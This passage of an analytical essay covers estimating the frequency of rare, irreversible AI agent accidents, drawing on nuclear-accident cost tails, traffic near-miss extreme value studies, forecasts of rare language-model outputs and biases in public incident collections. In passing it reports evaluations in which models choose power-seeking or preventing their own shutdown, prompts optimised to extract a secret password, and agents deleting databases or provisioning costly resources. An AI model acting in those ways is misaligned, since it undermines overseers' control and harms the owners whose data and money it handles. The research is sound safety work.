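The nuclear industry has a longer record of accident costs. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 events at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 and converted the damage, including deaths, into dollars. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the total. An average based on this record before March 2011 would have left out more than half of the damage the record now contains.

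The distribution of nuclear accident costs changed around 1980, soon after the Three Mile Island accident. Among events that cost at least $20 million, the median fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. Damage since then fits a power law with α of about 0.55, which corresponds to a tail shape of about 1.8. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that new safety measures suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, and that the industry also began to report more small events. Better backups could have a similar effect on agent accidents, removing many medium-sized losses but leaving the large ones in which the backups fail too.

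The tail is so heavy that the average depends on the assumed cost of the largest possible accident. The expected damage is about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much. Data from smaller accidents cannot show which limit is right.

Wheatley and colleagues also argue that the worst accidents come from a separate process. They call these accidents "dragon-kings", extremes larger than the curve for smaller events would predict. Their best evidence is the amount of radiation each accident released, measured on a logarithmic scale. Four accidents (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym) lie close together between 7 and 8, well above the line that fits releases between 2 and 5. A possible explanation is that an accident becomes uncontrollable once enough safeguards have failed.

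The statistical evidence that the largest releases form a separate group is thin. A model with such a group fits better than one without it (p = 0.04), but the test uses 15 events, and the researchers looked for a separate group after seeing those four stand apart. For damage in dollars, the p-values are around 0.1, and Wheatley and colleagues continue with an ordinary power law. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applies further tests to nuclear accidents and concludes that the largest are dragon-kings, but notes that the tests lose power when limited to the 20 largest events.

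If the claim is right, a curve fitted to small accidents will underestimate the largest ones however many small accidents it includes. Agent accidents could involve a separate process of this kind. Xu and colleagues give the example of a faulty model update that reaches every customer at once. Suppose each customer loses $100 in a normal year, but each year has a 1% chance of a bad update that raises the loss to $10,000. The mean is $199 per customer a year. If customers' losses were independent, the average across many customers would stay near that mean. Because a bad update affects them all together, the average has a standard deviation of about $985 however many customers there are. There is a 61% chance that 50 years pass without a bad update, and a curve fitted to those years would not reflect the risk of one.

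### The shortage of loss data for AI

Nobody appears to have published a severity distribution fitted to losses from AI agent accidents. Xu and colleagues say that insurers do not yet have a history of settled claims for agents, and instead set loss amounts by scenario, using 31 public cases as a guide to the scale. In an expert audit of 300 of their labels, 295 passed, but Xu and colleagues say this does not validate the size of the losses.

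*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, calls data on the cost of incidents scarce but growing, and suggests extrapolating from the same kinds of incident where no AI was involved. This makes sense for the cost of a single deletion, since rebuilding a database costs much the same whoever deleted it. The share of losses that are very large is harder to extrapolate, because it depends on how often agents reach large databases compared with small ones, and that may differ between agents and people.

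Public collections of AI incidents mostly lack a measure of loss that could replace claims:

- The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity on an ordinal scale, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). A rating of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the ratings can't supply the x in S(x).
- *RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law to 54,386 AI incidents, but the quantity is the number of news reports about each one, which measures attention.
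- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights incidents involving autonomous vehicles by severity. It rates 96% of them negligible or minor and only three as substantial, which is too few to fit a tail.

Other work bases the tail on assumptions. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) derives a heavy tail from a mathematical model in which a system jumps to a harmful state once some parameter passes a critical value. This is one way such a tail could arise, but Perrier fits no data and doesn't identify what the parameter would be in a real system. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), also by Perrier, starts from a known distribution for a similar non-AI task and adds a generalized Pareto tail, whose shape experts can choose. Experts who chose different shapes could produce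 very different forecasts, as in the example of 200 losses.

The nearest thing to a fitted curve for AI covers wrong answers. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight language models 10,000 factual questions and had other models grade each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). Because the scale stops at 4, the results can't show how the tail behaves when losses have no upper limit. But Wang did test whether small errors predict large ones, using criteria set in advance. For each model, Wang fitted a curve to errors on easy questions and extended it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones.

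The predictions were weak at ranking the models, with a correlation of 0.44 against a target of 0.75. The predicted number of severe errors was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. Wang found that the slope of the curve was about the same for easy and hard questions, but errors of every severity were more common on hard questions. The same could happen with agents if most recovered accidents come from routine work and permanent losses come from harder or less protected work. A curve fitted to the recovered accidents could then have the right shape and still predict too few permanent losses.

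## Forecasting unseen failures from measures of nearness

Fitting a curve to losses leaves out every case in which nothing was lost. An analyst can instead give each case a nearness score, a continuous measure of how close it came to failure. If the highest scores follow a regular pattern, the analyst can extend the pattern to the failure point and estimate how often future cases will pass that point. Road safety researchers have tested this idea against crash records since the 2000s, and AI researchers have recently applied it to rare outputs of language models.

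### Gaps between cars

In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) wanted to estimate how often cars collide at right angles at junctions with traffic lights, without waiting years for crashes. Their nearness score is the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where two paths cross and the next vehicle reaching it. A gap of five seconds is ordinary, half a second is a near miss, and zero is a collision.

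Songchitruksa and Tarko give the details in a longer report on the project, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*. They filmed 16 junctions in Indiana for about eight hours each and dropped four that had too few short gaps. For each of the other 12, they divided the recording into 15-minute blocks, took the one to three shortest gaps from each block and fitted an extreme value curve to them. The part of the curve beyond zero gave the expected number of collisions, which they scaled up to four years of daytime traffic. They made the estimates without crash records, so they could test them against actual crashes.

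The estimates for seven of the 12 junctions fell within the 95% intervals based on recorded crashes. The correlation between estimated and recorded crashes was about 0.22 across all 12 junctions. It was 0.93 without one junction that had a very large error, but about 0.64 when the junction with the most crashes (18 recorded, 36 estimated) was also left out. The estimate was zero at six junctions, but five of them had a total of 16 recorded crashes.

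The estimates were also very imprecise. For the junction with 18 crashes, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 850. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that they would need three to six weeks of observation to match the precision of four years of crash records.

They could explain two of the largest errors. At one junction, the curve implied 387 crashes in four years, but there had been 7. Queues from nearby traffic often backed up into this junction, so cars crept across each other's paths with short gaps but little danger. A one-second gap is much more dangerous when a driver runs a red light, but the method treated the two situations the same. At another junction, the estimate was 0, but there had again been 7 crashes. It had rained during the afternoon rush hour on the day of filming, and the gaps were longer than usual, probably because drivers were more careful.

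### Later tests on roads

A test on rear-end collisions produced a much larger underestimate. In the 100-car study, researchers fitted cameras and radar to about 100 cars and followed them for about a year. In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud scored near-crashes by how long the cars would have taken to collide at their current speeds. Only 29 of 384 near-crashes had good enough radar data. The curve they fitted to those 29 implied between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but 14 had occurred.

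Twelve of the 14 crashes happened in stop-start traffic, while all 29 near-crashes happened at higher speeds. The near-crashes therefore contained almost no information about the most common kind of crash. The study also counted any contact at any speed as a crash, so many of the 14 may have been gentle bumps. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson and Rootzén, 2014) concludes that these crashes have little relevance for improving safety. The near-crashes might still be a good guide to high-speed collisions, but the study had too few such collisions to check.

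Other results are more favourable. Jonasson and colleagues also describe a study of 117 drives along a 2.3-mile stretch of American highway, in which the score was the time left before the car would cross the edge of the road. The curve predicted 12 road departures a year, and recorded crashes from cars leaving the road averaged 1.8 a year. These figures are compatible, since a car can leave the road without crashing. A Virginia Tech study, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, compares the characteristics and contributing factors of crashes and near-crashes and concludes that near-crashes are a valid substitute for crashes in studying crash risk. This supports the idea that they share causes, but the study does not test whether a curve fitted to near-crashes predicts the right number of crashes.

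The forecast can change greatly depending on which cases count as near-crashes. Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, analysed left turns at a junction in Minsk. When they included only cases with less than 3.5 seconds to collision, the fitted tail shape was 1.10. With a cutoff of 5 seconds it was 0.09, which is close to an exponential curve. The 3.5-second curve gave each near-crash a 7% chance of being a crash. With 31 near-crashes in two days of filming, this implies about two crashes in two days, but the official record had five crashes of this type in 11 years. Drivers often don't report minor collisions, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. Borsos and colleagues got more reasonable results from a different fitting method, which uses only the amounts by which cases pass a threshold.

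Researchers have since improved the models. *Validating the Bayesian hierarchical extreme value model for traffic conflict-based crash estimation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found that pooling data from 11 Chinese motorway segments gave more accurate and precise estimates than fitting each segment separately. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (Niu, Sayed and colleagues, 2024) got better estimates at four Canadian junctions by letting the threshold for a near-crash vary with conditions. An earlier study of 4,189 lane changes, *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014), found crash estimates so variable that it recommends comparing roads by how extreme their near-crashes are expected to become. That comparison may be enough to decide which junction to rebuild, but an insurer or a regulator needs an estimate of how many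 failures to expect.

After two decades of this work, *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023) still lists which nearness measure to use and how large a sample is needed as open problems.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that probability as a nearness score. Their method has four steps:

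1. For each of several hundred test prompts, measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output. Testers can calculate this directly for a specific output, or sample many responses and count.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
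4. For a deployment with n prompts, find the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Using a straight line assumes that the scores have an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case of the generalized Pareto distribution. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption partly by extreme value theory and partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training.

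In an invented example, testers measure 1,000 prompts. The ten highest scores cover prompts from about the 1-in-100 level to the 1-in-1,000 level. Across that range, p rises from 1 in 100 million (10^(−8)) to 1 in 10,000 (10^(−4)), so the exponent halves. A straight line in ψ means that the exponent halves again with every further tenfold increase in rarity.

| How rare the prompt is | Exponent | Probability of the unwanted output | Source |
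|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | −0.5 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Testing each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly find no failure. But in a deployment with a million prompts, the worst prompt would produce the unwanted output about a third of the time.

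### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse, which falls outside the definition of an accident but poses the same statistical problem. They had a separate model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For four Anthropic models, they then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

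The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A log-normal curve fitted to all the scores, including the ordinary ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even large relative errors were usually small in absolute terms.

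A second set of tests is closer to agent accidents because it involves no attacker. Jones and colleagues gave a model different instructions about its role, such as acting as a health assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as gaining more power or preventing its own shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of the bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no test instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the ones where a developer would need a forecast. The log-normal curve had an average error of 0.12 on all questions and 0.18 on this second group. A model's answers to a short questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what it does as an agent with real tools.

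The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but they did not test this. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the experiments do not show what happens when people start using a model in a new way.

### Three sources of forecast error

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse why such forecasts go wrong. When the test set is large, the error in forecasting the highest deployment score is approximately

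forecast − actual = T + C − G

T is noise from having only a few high scores and from chance in which prompts turn up in deployment. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor. The usual fitting method makes T positive on average, because it treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event when that score is typically somewhat rarer on a log scale. The line then rises too fast and the forecast is too high. Assigning rarities to scores differently can remove this bias but not the randomness.

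C is the effect of curvature. The forecast is too high if very high scores are less common than a straight line implies, and too low if the tail is heavier than exponential.

G is the effect of a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment but not in the test set, and it can only make the forecast too low. In the 100-car study, for example, stop-start collisions were missing from the near-crashes, and the estimate was more than 100 times too low.

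Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they fitted the line to the highest scores among 250 prompts and compared its forecast with the highest score among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60.

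Forecasts in the misuse tests by Jones and colleagues were too low only about a third of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that a single model wrote all the prompts on a topic from the same instructions, so a small sample probably included most kinds of prompt. People's real requests are more varied. Agents' work is probably closer in variety to the toxic prompts, because users connect agents to many systems and give them many different tasks.

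### Training a model to fail predictably

A better forecasting method can't help if scores on common inputs contain little information about scores on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, make a forecast from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

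A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method prevents this by using only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

They tried it in two controlled settings, both built so that a small test set would usually lack the most dangerous kind of input:

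- In a password game, the model has a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Prompts optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of the inputs, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on. Training the model simply to lower its risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than 6.
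- In a grid of cells, a simulated agent has to reach a goal without entering traps. Only about 0.15% of layouts had traps. Training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than training the agent simply to perform well (15). When they also applied a correction to each forecast, the factors were 52 and 26.

Since these are squared errors, a factor of 60 means the typical error shrank about eightfold, and a factor of 14 means it shrank almost fourfold. The models also became safer. In the password game, the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. In the grid, the agent's worst result improved by a factor of 3.5.

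A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the model had not trained on. Earlier attempts on these prompts had destroyed the model's ability to give normal replies, because the term meant to preserve its behaviour applied at the wrong point in the response.

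Training against a score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covered only the first token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 with no leak in the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none.

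In another experiment, which resembles forecasting from recovered accidents, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test sets only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment sets from the others. The squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training still reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but the training data included the more dangerous prompts, which a developer with only mild cases wouldn't have. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and none of the models was an agent working with real files or databases.

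### Scores for agent accidents

The failures of the road studies suggest three tests for a nearness score for agent accidents. The score should be continuous, because an analyst can't fit a curve to two or three distinct values. It should mean the same thing in every case, unlike the one-second gaps in the Indiana queues. And it should measure how close a case came to permanent loss, so that a slightly worse score means the case came slightly closer and the end of the scale is the loss itself.

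| Candidate score | Continuous | Comparable across cases | On the path to permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of intact backups | No | Only if the backups are equally reliable | Yes |
| Time left before the deletion became final | Yes | Only under similar deletion rules | Yes |
| Age of the newest usable backup | Yes | Partly | No, it indicates how much would be lost |
| Chance that the agent repeats the harmful action | Yes | Yes, under the same test conditions | Only as far as the action |

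The number of intact backups is the easiest measure to record, but it has few possible values. It is also the same whether a company tests its one backup every night or has never opened it, though the tested backup is much safer. At PocketOS, the owner would have counted no usable copies of the recent data, but Railway had one. An analyst could instead use the probability that every remaining copy fails, but that requires the barrier-by-barrier probabilities of the precursor method, so the score would no longer be simpler than that method.

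The time left before a deletion became final is the closest equivalent of the gap between cars. Many services keep deleted data recoverable for a fixed period. If that period is 48 hours and the owner restores the data after 40, the margin is 8 hours, and the loss becomes permanent when the margin reaches zero.

Suppose a service has restored 400 deletions, 40 of them with less than 12 hours left. Those 40 used up an average of 3 of the last 12 hours. If the times follow an exponential curve, the chance of using up all 12 is e^(−12/3), or 1.8%, which implies about 0.7 permanent losses alongside the 400 restorations. But with only 40 cases, the 95% interval for the tail shape runs from about −0.3 to 0.3. Keeping the average at 3 hours, the implied number of losses is 0.008 at one end of that interval and 1.4 at the other. (This treats the 40 cases as a complete sample. If the service leaves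 out failed restorations, the analyst has to fit a curve that allows for their absence.)

The curve can also overestimate permanent losses because people act differently near the deadline. An owner who knows that the data will disappear in an hour will probably drop everything else to restore it, much as drivers may have left longer gaps in the rain. An owner who does not know about the deletion has no reason to hurry, so cases like this need a separate curve.

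The age of the newest usable backup fails the third test, though it is useful as a measure of severity. If PocketOS's backup had been six months old instead of three, more data would have been at stake, but Railway would have been no less likely to recover it.

A developer can measure the chance that an agent repeats a harmful action by replaying the session many times from the same starting point. This chance is the nearest equivalent of the probability that Jones and colleagues use. The developer can also replay sessions in which nothing went wrong, and so could score 1,000 ordinary sessions and extend the line to a million. To forecast permanent loss rather than harmful actions, the developer would multiply each session's probability by q for its setting, then fit the line to the products.

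Measuring small probabilities this way takes many repetitions. If a harmful action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, 100 repetitions will show none about 90% of the time. When Jones and colleagues had to measure probabilities by sampling, they used 100 responses per prompt, and 500 for topics where too few prompts had produced any unwanted output. An agent session can take far longer than a single response. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling early from prompts that are unlikely to score in the top ten, since only those scores affect the forecast.

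### Kinds of accident missing from the sample

No score can account for a kind of accident that is missing from the records. Suppose a company has records of 300 accidents, all deletions that someone noticed within a day. A curve fitted to their recovery times implies 10 permanent losses in the next 100,000 accidents. Now suppose that 1 accident in 1,000 is a deletion that nobody notices until the recovery window has closed. The chance that a sample of 300 contains none of these is 0.999^300, or 74%. The next 100,000 accidents would include about 100 of them, bringing the total permanent losses to about 110.

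The company can't discover the error by analysing the 300 records more carefully, because the same records could have come from a world where unnoticed deletions never happen. Any method that uses only those records gives the same forecast in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. This is true whether the method fits a straight line, a generalized Pareto curve or a neural network.

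If the records are a random sample of all accidents, they limit how common a kind of accident missing from them can be. By the rule of three, a kind that is absent from 300 accidents probably makes up no more than 1% of all accidents. That would still allow up to 1,000 permanent losses in 100,000 accidents, 100 times the number the curve implies.

If the company records only recovered accidents, it cannot set even this limit, because accidents that always end in permanent loss never appear in its records, however common they are.

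A forecaster therefore needs information from outside the sample. One option is importance sampling, in which testers include many dangerous situations and weight the results by how common each situation is in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, although testing on a disposable copy of a database reduces that risk. Testers also have to think of each situation beforehand and estimate how often it occurs. To test for unnoticed deletions, a company could run its restore drills on rarely used archives without warning the staff who would have to notice the missing data.

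## How reporting selects which accidents are counted

A company's log of every accident its agents cause covers only that company. To forecast for agents in general, analysts combine accidents from many owners, and they learn of most of these because someone chose to write about them publicly. If people are more likely to write about a permanent loss than about one they repaired, the share of permanent losses in the collection will be higher than the true non-recovery probability q.

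### How the main collections are built

The AI Incident Database invites the public to submit incidents, and its editors filter the submissions and group reports of the same event. Wei and Heim note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an accident. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to add severity ratings and possible causes to the database's reports, but this doesn't add accidents that nobody submitted.

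The OECD's monitor uses software to find media reports on the web and classify the events they describe, so an accident can appear there only if a journalist thought it was worth reporting.

The Agent Incident Registry is more relevant, because it covers only events with an agent-specific mechanism such as tool use or delegated authority. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates, then merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. Only 92 of these are safety failures with no attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm. Another 285 are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those involved real harm. The overall share of harmful events therefore depends mainly on how much security researchers publish. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but leaving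 out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises that to 40%. The registry can't supply a value of q, because too few of its sources have information on whether the damage was reversible.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched the GitHub issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models cut 16,586 issues to 789 candidates. Human reviewers then discarded bugs with no operational impact, which removed many of the mildest cases, and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 150 as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 as high, meaning severe but recoverable. They counted wasted money as irreversible harm. In one critical case, an agent set up an oversized cloud database, and the owner found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. Al Hasan and Biswas expect issue trackers to over-represent visible, severe failures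 and to miss many that companies resolve internally.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) published a separate count for Cyera, a company that sells data-security products. They began with 7,246 records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and other sources. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, reviewed the results by hand, and kept 344 cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no attacker. They write that the damage is usually irreversible but don't count the irreversible cases. They also report 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm in the text, but 69 and 10 in the chart. They concede that the collection favours incidents "public and dramatic enough to be reported".

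*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study behind an experimental file system called YoloFS, uses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of software vulnerabilities. Confirmed harm occurred in 158 cases, while 49 reports only demonstrate how an attack could work. Among cases where the researchers could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial ones), 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. The cases include leaks of secrets, which are irreversible, and some attacks, so the 40% does not describe accidents alone.

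These collections are not independent samples. Cyera's includes records from two of the others, and the two GitHub-based studies both contain many issues about Claude Code. The PocketOS deletion appears in at least three collections. If a user recovers from an accident by running a restore command and carries on working, the accident is probably not in any of them.

### The selection formula

Suppose agents cause U unrecoverable accidents and R recoverable ones. Let p_U be the reporting probability of an unrecoverable accident, meaning the chance that it enters a given collection, and p_R the same chance for a recoverable one. On average the collection contains U × p_U unrecoverable accidents and R × p_R recoverable ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

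observed odds = (U/R) × (p_U/p_R)

The true odds U/R equal q/(1 − q), so the collection has the correct odds only if the two reporting probabilities are equal. Both can be low. If people report 10% of each kind, the collection misses 90% of accidents but still has the correct odds.

In an invented example, 1,000 accidents include 10 permanent losses, so q is 1%. If people report half of the permanent losses and 1% of the recovered accidents, the collection has 5 permanent losses and about 10 recovered accidents, so about a third of its accidents are permanent losses. A collection a hundred times as large would have the same proportion, but its confidence interval would be much narrower and more misleading.

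A forecaster who knows the ratio p_U/p_R can correct the observed odds by dividing them by that ratio. In the file reports, 40% of cases are unrecoverable and 60% are recoverable, so the observed odds are about 0.67. The table gives the value of q that these odds would imply for several ratios.

| How many times as likely people are to report an unrecoverable accident | Implied q |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% |
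| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 80 | 0.8% |

The 290 reports are compatible with every row, because they contain no information about the accidents that people did not report.

### Session logs and public reports compared

Estimating the ratio requires a second sample, in which an accident's outcome does not affect whether it is included. The closest available sample is the 20,574 coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed. In those sessions, damage was hard to reverse in 11 cases and easily reversed in 1,361, so the odds of it being hard to reverse were about 0.008. The odds in the file reports are roughly 80 times as high. If both samples covered the same accidents under the same definitions, people would be about 80 times as likely to report an unrecoverable accident as a recoverable one.

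Part of the gap could be chance, because 11 is a small count. The exact 95% Poisson interval, the standard interval for a count of rare independent events, runs from 5.5 to 19.7. Using those limits in place of 11 gives a gap of 46 to 165 times.

The definitions also differ, which makes the gap look smaller. Damage that needed substantial reconstruction counts as hard to reverse in the session logs but as recoverable in the file study. Counting the 29% of cases in the file study that were hard to repair as hard to reverse gives odds of 69 to 31, or 2.2, which is about 275 times the odds in the session logs.

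The populations differ in the opposite direction. Most of the easily reversed damage in the sessions was to the code the agent was working on, such as a broken build, and few people would report that as misuse of files. Excluding damage to code or task state leaves 10 hard-to-reverse cases and 322 easily reversed ones in the sessions, which shrinks the gap from 80 to about 21, or from 275 to about 72 with the matched definitions. This adjustment probably goes too far, because some of the excluded damage may have been to source files that the agent overwrote.

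Labelling errors could matter even more, because GPT-5.4's severity labels were often wrong. It also labelled the damage as unobservable in about 147 episodes, or 0.9% of the total. If all of those were permanent losses, which is unlikely, the odds in the session logs would rise to 0.12 and the original gap would fall from 80 to about 6.

Public reports therefore probably over-represent unrecoverable accidents, since the odds in the file reports are higher under each of these adjustments. But the size of the bias is too uncertain for a useful correction. A ratio of 6 would imply that q is about 10%, and a ratio of 165 would imply 0.4%.

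Some of the gap may be a real difference rather than bias. Tang and colleagues note that their sessions under-represent private projects and internal company use. If companies let agents work on live databases more often than the developers in those sessions do, q could be higher among the companies' accidents.

Al Hasan and Biswas's collection has 150 failures rated critical and 397 rated lower, which gives odds of 0.38. That is close to the 0.67 from the file reports, but both studies rely mainly on GitHub issues, so they could easily share the same bias.

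### Missing accidents and outdated entries

The most obvious reason for the ratio to be above one is that people repair some accidents without reporting them. A developer who restores a file in a minute has little to gain from reporting the loss, and a journalist has little to write about.

The recovered accidents that become famous are also unusual. The PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit stories spread largely because the data seemed to be gone for good. An analyst who estimated how close these accidents came to permanent loss and applied the average to all recovered accidents would probably overestimate the danger.

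Other influences lower the ratio. A company that has permanently lost its customers' data may face lawsuits and cancelled contracts, so it has a reason not to disclose the loss. Such silence is hard to detect, as public records of bank losses show. De Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, sorted losses into seven types and found that business disruption and system failure, the type most like a deleted database, was one of the two with the fewest cases. They could not tell whether such losses were rare or whether banks rarely disclosed them.

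Losses that nobody notices also go unreported. In the file reports where the user's awareness was known, 10% of users discovered the harm only later and 8% were still unaware of it. The collection includes the unaware users only because security researchers reported their cases. Backups often expire before an unnoticed deletion is discovered, so the ratio could be below one for some classes of accident, such as the deletion of rarely used archives. A single correction for all accidents would therefore be wrong.

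Early entries can also record the wrong outcome for an accident. For example, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry on PocketOS leaves out the recovery. Halamish and Tokarev's article, published a month after the recovery, also describes the deletion without saying that the data was recovered. The AI Incident Database's *Here we go again* (2026), a copy of a PC Gamer article, includes the recovery, but its headline mentions only the deletion of the database and "all backups". Anyone sorting cases by headline would therefore record a permanent loss.

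The selection formula doesn't account for misclassified accidents. Suppose a collection contains 20 permanent losses and 80 recovered accidents, but the editors never learn about 10 of the recoveries. They would count 30 permanent losses and 70 recovered accidents, which raises the odds of permanent loss from 0.25 to 0.43. Editors could correct much of this error by contacting the owners again after a few months, which is far easier than finding accidents that nobody reported.

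### When the harm removes the reporter

In the extreme case, p_U is zero because the accident removes the people or records needed to report it. A small business may close after losing its records, or an agent may delete the only logs of what it did. The collection then contains only recovered accidents, no matter how common permanent ones are.

Researchers who study human extinction have analysed this problem mathematically. Milan Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model in which P is the probability of a catastrophe and Q is the chance that humans survive it. People are around to study the past if no catastrophe happened, which has probability 1 − P, or if one happened and they survived, which has probability PQ. The chance that they find a catastrophe in their past is therefore

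PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to only 9%, so people who relied on their own history would greatly underestimate the risk. As odds, it is P/(1 − P) × Q, which is the selection formula with Q in place of p_U/p_R.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow". More is missing for the worst catastrophes, because observers are least likely to survive them. Tegmark and Bostrom argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, since observers can exist only where life has survived. They propose an upper limit on the rate of such events, based on how late Earth formed compared with other planets. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early.

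Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that the shadow biases estimates in this way. One way to put the objection is that survival is itself evidence of a lower risk. Suppose the risk of human extinction is either 1% or 50% per century. A historian looking back over ten centuries would find no extinction under either hypothesis. But the chance of humans lasting ten centuries is 90% at the lower risk and 0.1% at the higher one, so the historian's existence favours the lower risk by about 900 to 1. A historian who takes their own existence for granted before comparing the hypotheses loses this evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

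Forecasters of agent accidents seldom have to settle this dispute, because they are comparing reports from many companies and their own existence doesn't depend on the outcome. If the companies that lost everything send no reports, the remaining reports are a biased sample, just as surviving restaurants are a biased sample for studying why restaurants close. The solution is to find a record that the harm can't erase, such as a cloud provider's deletion logs, which may still exist after a customer has gone out of business.

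### Correcting for the size of losses

De Fontnouvelle and colleagues tried to correct for selective reporting of bank losses. They used two commercial databases of losses above $1 million, which vendors compiled from news reports and court and regulatory filings. Large losses are more likely to become public than small ones, so a curve fitted directly to the databases would make large losses seem more common than they are.

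Their model gives each loss its own hidden threshold, and a loss becomes public only if it exceeds that threshold. Let f(x) be the distribution of all losses, and let G(x) be the chance that the threshold is below x, which is also the reporting probability for a loss of size x. The distribution of public losses is then

f(x)G(x) / ∫ f(x)G(x) dx

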